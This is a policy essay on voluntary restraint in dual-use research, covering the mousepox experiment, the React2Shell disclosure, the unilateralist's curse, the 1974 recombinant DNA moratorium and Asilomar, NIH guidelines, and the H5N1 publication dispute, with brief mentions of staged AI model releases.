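# Voluntary restraint in dual-use research: moratoriums in biology, coordinated disclosure in software security, and what they imply for AI

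## What self-governance is and how to judge whether it worked

Some research done for good reasons produces knowledge, organisms or tools that others could use to do serious harm. Researchers have sometimes responded by voluntarily pausing experiments, withholding results from publication, or reporting a flaw to people who could fix it before telling the public. Researchers in biology and computer security both have long experience of such restraint but practise it quite differently, as an experiment on a mouse virus and a flaw in a piece of web software illustrate.

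In 2001 Australian researchers published work that had begun as an attempt to control mouse populations. They added a gene that affects the immune system to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting worry that someone might make a similar change to smallpox and so defeat the vaccine. Biologists call experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties gain-of-function research. In disputes over safety, the term refers more narrowly to experiments that make a pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease) spread more easily or do more harm.

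The software flaw was in React, a code library for building websites. It was a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use. By sending a specially built request, an outsider could make a server using certain versions of React run the outsider's code. Lachlan Davidson reported this privately to the technology company Meta on 29 November 2025. According to React (2025), engineers had a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, by 1 December and spent the next two days checking it with hosting companies. On 3 December they published the patch and announced the vulnerability, but held back further details until users had installed the new version. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, estimated that the first real public exploit, a working method or program for using the vulnerability, appeared about 30 hours after the announcement.

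Both cases involve dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results or products that could also be used to cause serious harm. The mousepox paper alerted vaccine designers to a danger but might also have shown a bioterrorist what to do, and knowledge of the React flaw helped both the engineers who repaired it and the criminals who broke in. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. The definition is loose because almost any research could serve some bad purpose, as Selgelid (2016) points out in *Gain-of-Function Research*, so policy needs a threshold. US policy sets one with the category "dual-use research of concern". The definition reproduced in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* covers only life science research that one can reasonably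 expect to yield something whose misuse would pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

Self-governance means rules that a research community or an industry sets and enforces on itself, without legal compulsion. Davidson followed such a rule when he contacted Meta before going public. The line between self-governance and government control is blurry. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on dual-use biology, but it had no legal authority over the publication of two bird flu papers it reviewed in 2011, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Funders can refuse to pay for a kind of experiment, but this binds only the people they fund. A US pharmaceutical company paid for the construction of infectious horsepox, another relative of smallpox, so the work fell outside rules written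 for government grants.

### Four forms of restraint

Researchers can decide, together or individually, not to do a piece of work. A voluntary moratorium is a collective agreement to stop a defined kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. Molecular biologists agreed to one in 1974 for certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Individuals also stop work, mostly without publicity. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result. Deciding not to start requires foreseeing the danger, and people later disagree about whether it was foreseeable. A second Australian group argued that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, favour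 assessing risk at the outset but concede that this is difficult when a project aims at a general capability with many possible uses.

They can also do the work and keep some or all of it out of print. In 2013 researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and a journal allowed them to publish without the genetic sequence. Withholding it looked responsible, but it left few other groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the strain, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The alarm had been at least partly false, and secrecy had kept out the researchers best placed to notice.

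A third form is to tell those who can fix the problem before telling anyone else. Software security calls this coordinated disclosure, and it depends on someone being able to fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why it suits software. Engineers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users at little cost. They also give two counterexamples. For some viruses, defenders cannot prepare a vaccine however much warning they get. And in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, a flaw whose only complete remedy was to give up master-key locks.

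Finally, developers can limit who gets the product. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-2, a text-generating model, but at first withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse, then released them in stages. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. For some months, the team gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked by e-mail.

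Actual decisions tend to mix these forms. Whittlestone and Ovadya split any release into its content, timing and distribution. The React engineers made a choice about each when they gave hosting companies early notice, waited four days before telling the public, and left out the technical details.

### Why well-meaning people find it hard

Science rewards openness and speed rather than restraint. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. Many funders now require researchers to make their data public. Prizes go to whoever was first, so a scientist who waits a year out of caution may lose the credit to one who did not. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* also describes a long history of researchers who denied any duty to consider how others might use their discoveries.

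If a rival group will publish the same result next month, holding back seems to sacrifice a career and protect nobody. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their copy, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning as a guide to conduct, because every group in a field can excuse itself by pointing at the others. They would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That question is useful in a field that can reach some agreement, but it gives less help to a single laboratory that knows its competitors have agreed to nothing. Even then, a delay may be worthwhile if defenders can use the time.

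The harm also falls largely on people who had no part in the decision. Selgelid reports a common objection to risky pathogen work, that scientists impose serious risks on a public that has neither consented nor had an adequate say. In software, the people exposed are those who run the program or rely on it. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies, describes a server on which an intruder installed cryptocurrency-mining software two days after the React announcement. Several more intruders followed over the next two days. The server's operators found out when a user told them that someone had defaced the website.

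### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every researcher cared only about the common good, restraint would tend to fail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a statistical explanation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor's judgement decides for all. Bostrom and his colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner is usually the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

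Take an experiment that would in truth do more harm than good, and *n* laboratories able to perform it. Each laboratory estimates the value honestly and goes ahead only if the estimate comes out positive. Let *p* be the chance that a given laboratory errs badly enough to go ahead. It refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If the laboratories err independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one proceeds is therefore

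1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, a rate of error that most people would consider respectable, the results are these:

| Laboratories | Chance that all refrain | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 40 | 13% | 87% |

In the full model, *p* depends on how harmful the step is and how widely the estimates scatter. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, so a laboratory wrongly goes ahead when its error is larger than the harm. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, *p* is about 16%, and with four laboratories the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

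The formula assumes that laboratories decide independently, but they read the same journals and often the same risk assessments. If they all relied on one report and erred only when it did, the chance that at least one proceeds would stay at 5% however many laboratories there were. In a more realistic intermediate case, a shared misconception arises one time in ten and gives every laboratory an even chance of going ahead, while without it none would. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twenty proceeds is about 10%, far below 64%. When that happens, about half of them proceed together. Dependence can also push the true figure above the formula's, if the restraint of others makes a result more tempting because the credit for it is still unclaimed. Laboratories also differ in *p*. If one enthusiast has an even chance of proceeding, the chance that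 at least one laboratory proceeds is at least 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position be less ready to act alone. They can pool their information, defer to an existing institution, or vote. The 1974 moratorium is cited as a case in which scientists created a collective procedure where none existed. An actor who cannot consult the others can still hold back unless its estimate of the action's value is more than barely positive. Under the model's assumptions, the right threshold is about half a standard deviation of the estimation error when there are two actors and about one standard deviation when there are four.

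*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges that much progress came from people who ignored their peers' disapproval. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main point. The first paper replies that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier scholars were perhaps so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. Neither reply settles how often acting alone has helped. It remains true that a harmful step is more likely to be taken when more people can each decide to take it, but so is a beneficial step that most of the field wrongly fears. And where each member of a group can block a project, too little gets done. The case for collective restraint is therefore strongest where a mistake would be grave and hard to undo.

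### Four tests of success

An episode of restraint can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions. Did people comply? Did the pause last until its purpose was met? Did it lower risk compared with what would otherwise have happened? Did a durable rule follow?

Compliance is the easiest criterion to check if someone knows who could have done the work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. That is few enough for an observer to follow, but nobody has a comparable list of the people able to find a flaw in a popular program.

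A pause should be judged by whether it served its purpose, and in the React case only the first of two did. The first silence was meant to last until a patch was ready, and it did. The engineers meant the second, over the technical details, to last until users had installed the patch, but it broke down within about 30 hours. Davidson published his own exploits several hours after the first exploit from another source began to circulate.

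A rule can last without being a law. After two contested papers in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen manuscripts for content that could be misused. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped, although the agreement had no legal force. A rule that lasts for decades can still be a poor one, for example if it covers the wrong laboratories.

The effect on risk matters most, but researchers can rarely measure it. They would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without restraint, and in biology the feared event is so rare that there are almost no cases to count. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which assessed gain-of-function research for the US government, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in such work in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.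 Even at 0.1% a year, a decade with no restraint would have about a 99% chance of passing without such a pandemic, so a quiet decade after a moratorium is very weak evidence that the moratorium helped.

Smaller accidents are easier to count. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or a second case. Laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004 show that such infections can spread, but there were too few outbreaks to estimate how likely that is. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two members of the Gryphon team argued that reducing risk requires basic research on biosafety (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). Deliberate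 misuse is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the intentions of unknown people, and an attack that never happened because the method was unpublished leaves no trace. A full account would also subtract the harm restraint causes from its benefits, such as when a treatment is delayed because nobody could see the sequence.

Investigators have more evidence in software than in biology. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, reports in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* that it saw attempts to exploit the React flaw within hours of the announcement. The server that JPCERT/CC examined received suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses in three days, but the logs had not kept the contents of the requests, so the analysts had to infer their purpose. Nobody can know what would have happened that week if Davidson had published everything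 on 29 November. But people constantly find software vulnerabilities and handle them under different rules, so researchers can at least compare one group with another. Biology has had too few moratoriums for that kind of comparison.

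## How a moratorium begins and ends: recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

The 1974 moratorium among molecular biologists grew out of an experiment that one laboratory had already abandoned. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, began preparing to move genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into the bacterium *E. coli*. She meant to attach the viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, so that the bacteria would multiply the viral genes for study. When she explained this plan at a summer course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, who taught the course, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. A strain carrying tumour genes might escape and spread among people, so he contacted Berg and urged him to stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

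Berg at first saw no real danger. He lectured on the work in Sicily that summer, and according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight. In October his colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, making recombinant DNA, a molecule that combines DNA from different organisms. But that winter Berg decided nobody in his laboratory would put the hybrid into living cells. Mertz had already dropped the project, partly because she doubted that scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all. When she made the hybrid again in 1972, by a much simpler method, she sterilised it instead of testing whether bacteria would copy it.

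Berg then organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Francis Black of Yale argued there that precautions would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research would save. Berg compared continuing without trying to define the hazards to playing Russian roulette with other people's health. He also had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All had been exposed, though none had fallen ill.

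Berg's restraint bound only his own laboratory. Mertz's method, which used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to one another, was easy for other groups to use. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had built hybrid plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and got *E. coli* to copy them. Yi argues that the halt to tumour-virus work had given them the opportunity. Other scientists wrote to ask for plasmids, and some were planning the experiment that Berg had given up, an example of the unilateralist's curse. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

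Boyer announced the resistance experiment in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, then wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine. They warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the matter. *Science* published their letter in September. Singer suggested her friend Berg as the committee's chairman.

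By the time the committee met in April 1974, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria were transcribing it into RNA. This made the problem more serious, because genes for toxins might also work in bacteria.

### What the Berg letter asked people to stop

The committee's letter appeared on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

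- **Type 1** was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

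The signatories asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to defer, plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow had done. They were concerned because many animal cells contain DNA resembling that of tumour viruses. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for a meeting of scientists from all over the world early the next year.

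The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that they might be holding up worthwhile science. They were also vague about when the deferral would end, saying only that it would last until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The planned meeting therefore mattered because it set a date by which somebody would have to decide. The letter's narrow scope probably helped too, since most molecular biologists could tell whether it covered their own experiments, and those who had to stop could usually work on something else.

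### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 150 people gathered at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, among them a few lawyers and 16 reporters who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Working groups had already sorted possible experiments by hazard. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the experiments safely.

In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded that most of the work should go ahead under containment. They wrote that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary clinical laboratory practice, including wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking. Low-risk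 work needed restricted access and safety cabinets for any procedure that produced a fine spray. Moderate-risk work also needed gloves, filtered vacuum lines and air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, so that air leaked in rather than out. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers on exit and treatment of all waste.

They put even more weight on biological barriers. Researchers could use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA) unable to spread to other hosts. An escape would then matter much less. The organisers expected these barriers to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude", but wanted investigators to test weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

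The change from the 1974 letter was not a simple lifting of restrictions:

| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate- or high-risk containment if the bacteria are established human pathogens |
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Defer | Still defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate-risk containment, in most cases with weakened hosts and vectors |
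| Joining DNA from warm-blooded animals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk containment with weakened hosts and vectors |
| Joining DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Low-risk containment with the safest hosts and vectors available |
| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Not singled out | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make harmful products | Not singled out | Defer |

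After the meeting, a scientist who wanted to clone a mouse gene (have bacteria copy it) was in some ways more restricted than during the moratorium. The letter had urged only caution for such work, but the meeting's terms required special bacteria and vectors that others were still developing. Not everyone at the meeting agreed to these terms.

### The NIH Guidelines

On the day the conference closed, the new NIH committee met and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and these rules replaced it without a gap.

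Detailed guidelines did not appear until mid-1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that each type of experiment received a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. P1 was standard practice, P2 added a few precautions such as avoiding sprays, P3 required the whole laboratory to be under negative pressure, and P4 required the airlocks and exit showers used for the most dangerous known pathogens. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so altered that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

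The two scales made the system flexible, but the top levels were a serious obstacle. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in one. He hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead, because the guidelines were aimed at the unknown fragments that might come along with natural DNA.

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. It had no such power over companies, but privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines too, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission.

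### Compliance, and what the breaches cost

The National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 moratorium as "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knew of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, so both judgements rest on the absence of reported violations, but they are still fairly credible. The field was small, and researchers depended on one another for enzymes and plasmids, so suppliers often knew what their colleagues were planning. A secret experiment would also have been hard to publish. The pause was also short, and Cook-Deegan suspects that researchers would have been much less patient with a permanent limit, or with one they thought scientifically unsound.

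The 1976 guidelines lasted longer than the moratorium and applied while researchers were racing to clone valuable genes. Researchers broke them at least twice, and a third apparent violation turned out to be confusion over paperwork.

In January 1977, Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF who had been in the country for six months, heard by telephone through another laboratory that the NIH committee had approved a new plasmid, pBR322. Neither he nor his colleague Peter Seeburg realised that the NIH director still had to certify it. Ullrich learned this on 4 February but kept using it, and about a month later he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene ever cloned. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chairman had spoken to NIH. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. His laboratory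 directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach.

*Science* revealed it in September. Months of press coverage and a Senate hearing followed, but the investigations at UCSF and NIH ended in "no further action". Ullrich lost mainly his first set of clones and several weeks. The university faced longer-term consequences. The published experiment had apparently been finished only three weeks after the substitute plasmid was certified, and some people suspected that the researchers had not done it as they described. In the 1990s a federal judge ruled against the university in a dispute over the insulin patent and cast doubt on the investigators' 1977 conclusions. The university appealed.

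Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. Dahl (1977) reported in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* that in December 1977 NIH stopped him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA because he had missed a deadline for filing a safety agreement. A graduate student had also alleged that he was doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. Hays, in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*, put the grant at $112,000 and reported that investigators found no evidence of unsafe practice and divided the blame for the missing form among NIH, Harvard and Thomas. By then he had lost about five months of recombinant DNA work and received much hostile publicity.

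In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with the blood disease thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also violated the rules protecting human subjects. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants early, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money. Cook-Deegan thought the damage to Cline's reputation was worse than these penalties, and that breaking the rules protecting patients was far more serious than breaking the DNA guidelines.

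These cases are weak evidence of how firmly NIH enforced the guidelines themselves. A real breach at UCSF brought no formal penalty, while a grant at Harvard was frozen over a missing form. Cline was punished severely, but largely for what he did to patients. Cook-Deegan nevertheless judges the system a remarkable success, because nearly everyone followed it. Yi is more sceptical and cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who thought it had seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". One laboratory's attitude cannot show how many breaches went unreported, but it is a reason to treat the few known cases as a minimum.

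### How the rules loosened

The Asilomar statement anticipated that many hazards might turn out smaller than feared, and called for regular reassessment. NIH began to relax the guidelines for work on the DNA of higher organisms in late 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s. By then, scientists had handled engineered bacteria for years and found the dangers minimal. They had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they were unlikely to accidentally produce working animal proteins from natural genes.

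If the hazards were small, the moratorium probably prevented little harm. But nobody could have known that in July 1974, and seven months was a modest delay for finding out more. The stronger complaint is that for years afterward, researchers had to satisfy requirements based on early guesses. The 1976 guidelines were supposed to be revised frequently but included no special procedure for doing so, and proposals to relax them could look like attempts to evade them.

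In March 1977, when protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington sang "We shall not be cloned", two bills to regulate the research were already before Congress. Fourteen more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan recalls that people at the time assumed a law would pass and argued about what it would contain. Congress passed none of the bills, partly because fear of accidents was receding and NIH already had a working system. Pressure from interested parties may also have contributed. In *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira wrote that the subject was keeping lobbyists busy.

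Local politicians moved faster. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* credits a Boston newspaper's June 1976 cover line, "Biohazards at Harvard", with helping to start months of controversy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the university wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council imposed a moratorium and rescinded it in early 1977 after a bitter debate. Several other local governments adopted similar measures. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, represented people who lived next to the laboratories. He went to the Washington forum to complain that nobody had invited him and to ask who would control the research. The biologists had ended their own moratorium two years earlier on terms they had written themselves.

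### The case against Asilomar

Many critics share Vellucci's objection that the wrong people were deciding. Yi recounts that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the direction of research. They did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the techniques in weapons from discussion. He said the first raised ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical discussion of hazards.

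Excluding eugenics and weapons was a sensible way to reach agreement in under four days. The participants could roughly estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a sewer, but they had no comparable way to settle a dispute about eugenics. Leaving out weapons, however, removed half of the dual-use problem, because containment protects against accidents but does not stop someone who intends a release. The conference also left no guidance on experiments that might be safe to perform but dangerous to publish.

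Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own work. At a public hearing on the draft guidelines in 1976, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that outsiders might think the scientists who wrote them had vested interests, since they did such experiments themselves, and he asked NIH to consult more widely. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff opposed making NIH the regulator, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH was both the main funder of the research and a leading centre of biomedical research. It issued the guidelines largely as the scientists had recommended. Some years later, its committee answered part of the criticism by adding experts on law, ethics and consumer advocacy and meeting in public.

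The financial interests were more concrete than Curtiss suggested. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their techniques. Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, but most participants at Asilomar did not know. When one of Cohen's co-authors on the original experiments asked him about it during the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it. His defence was that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to a university rather than private business. He later added that Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence in the cloning races of the late 1970s that patents improved safety. Regardless, the participants who had to accept or reject the terms at Asilomar deserved to know that two of the letter's signatories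 had a patent pending.

The most serious charge is that scientists regulated themselves so that nobody else would. Cohen openly fought legislation, and Berg and Singer later argued in the conference's favour that scientists had avoided restrictive laws by being forthright. This does not show that the moratorium was a tactic. Berg had stopped his own experiment in 1971, when no politician was asking him to, and Cohen, Boyer and Morrow overtook him as a result. The signatories of 1974 also asked a government agency to write rules, but they chose the agency that funded them, and its guidelines had no legal force over privately funded laboratories. A statute might have closed that gap, but it might also have been much harder to relax once the early fears had faded, as Cook-Deegan points out about laws in other areas of genetics.

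### A proposed replacement

The 1976 guidelines, amended many times, are still in use, but on 19 August 2026 NIH published for comment a draft policy that would replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a much wider scope. The current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new policy would also cover biomedical laboratory research with unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease) wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

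Some controls would loosen. According to a comparison of the two sets of rules by NIH (2026), one or a few members of an institution's biosafety committee could approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, whereas the full committee must currently approve them. Institutions would no longer have to report the more minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to post all incident reports on a public website. Outsiders can currently obtain reports through freedom of information requests, which is how an environmental group discovered Thomas's missing form in 1977.

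The method of enforcement would stay the same. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, including work that others fund. Institutions that take no NIH money would not be bound by it, and NIH is asking the public how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily. As of 7 October 2026, the policy was still a draft, open for comment until 19 October, and the existing guidelines still applied. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

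## A pause under dispute: bird flu research, 2011–2013

The virologists who paused bird flu research in January 2012 had already made the viruses in question and written two papers about them, whereas the molecular biologists of 1974 agreed to stop before most of them had done the experiments that worried them. The virologists and their critics therefore had to argue about both whether to publish the results and whether to continue the work.

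H5N1 is a strain of influenza that devastates poultry and occasionally infects people, nearly always through contact with birds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* put the number of human cases since 2003 at roughly 600. About 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. The true rate may be lower because doctors can miss mild cases, but seasonal influenza kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it rarely spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily.

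Two groups showed that viruses of this type could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use because the infection resembles the human disease in some respects. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam used a mutated H5N1. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, used a hybrid of H5N1 and the influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. In both cases a handful of genetic changes was enough. Lewis and colleagues point out that the mutations in Fouchier's virus had all been found in wild strains already, though not all in the same one. A similar virus might therefore arise naturally, but neither experiment could show how likely that was, or whether the viruses would spread between people.

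Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called them "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers repeated these remarks widely and then reported that he had submitted the details to *Science*. People feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory and that someone might use the paper to make another.

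### Earlier disputes over publication

Biologists had argued about dangerous papers before, and had published them. The mousepox paper appeared in full in 2001. In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed that they might sometimes have to alter or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit, but left each journal to decide when. In 2005 *Science* and *Nature* published work on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The work included the last parts of the virus's genetic sequence and an account of its reconstruction. The newly formed NSABB reviewed the research and supported publication.

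Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, later said that in the few cases the NSABB had reviewed before H5N1, it had found that the benefits outweighed the potential harm. The 2003 agreement had therefore never been tested by a hard case at the board. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no precedent, as of 2011, for withholding the results of publicly funded research over dual-use risk once they had been submitted to a journal.

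### The request to withhold details

On 20 December 2011 NIH announced that the NSABB had reviewed both manuscripts and recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The official statements, collected in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), describe these recommendations as non-binding. But the recommendations came from the government, which had funded the research through Fauci's institute.

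Members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science* the following month. They wrote that they had voted unanimously because the potential harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefit of publishing in full. They worried that a person, an organisation or a government might use the details to cause a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. They still wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that health authorities could prepare. Publishing the conclusion without the method seemed to keep most of the benefit while avoiding most of the risk.

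The argument depended on getting the omitted details to people with a good use for them. A laboratory that monitors bird flu can look for worrying mutations only if it knows which ones they are. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that both journals were willing to cut details from the papers if someone found a way to share them with responsible scientists. The US government said it was working on one, and Fouchier expected to see it by late February.

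### Why redaction failed

Instead, in mid-February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva for two days, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers, then discussed how restricted access would work. Someone would have to run the system, decide who qualified, and send the details securely to laboratories in many countries with different laws. Every recipient would have to keep the details confidential. The group concluded that no such system existed and that nobody could build one soon enough, so it rejected redaction for these two papers. It accepted that other papers might require such a system.

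Some participants also doubted that the cuts would keep the missing details secret. Both groups had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what had been removed. In that case, redaction would have been more certain to inconvenience public health laboratories than to stop a capable attacker. It might still have hindered a less skilled attacker, but the meeting's report gives no estimate of how much.

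The research also raised a diplomatic difficulty, because the researchers had obtained H5N1 viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. In May 2011, after several years of hard negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed on a framework under which countries share influenza viruses and receive benefits in return. WHO warned on 30 December that the H5N1 research must not undermine it. At a US workshop on the controversy, an audience member familiar with the negotiations recalled that some countries had earlier stopped sharing viruses freely after learning that WHO was passing their samples to vaccine developers while they got nothing. If the research had been published in redacted form, scientists in a country that had supplied a virus would have needed someone else's permission to read the full findings about it.

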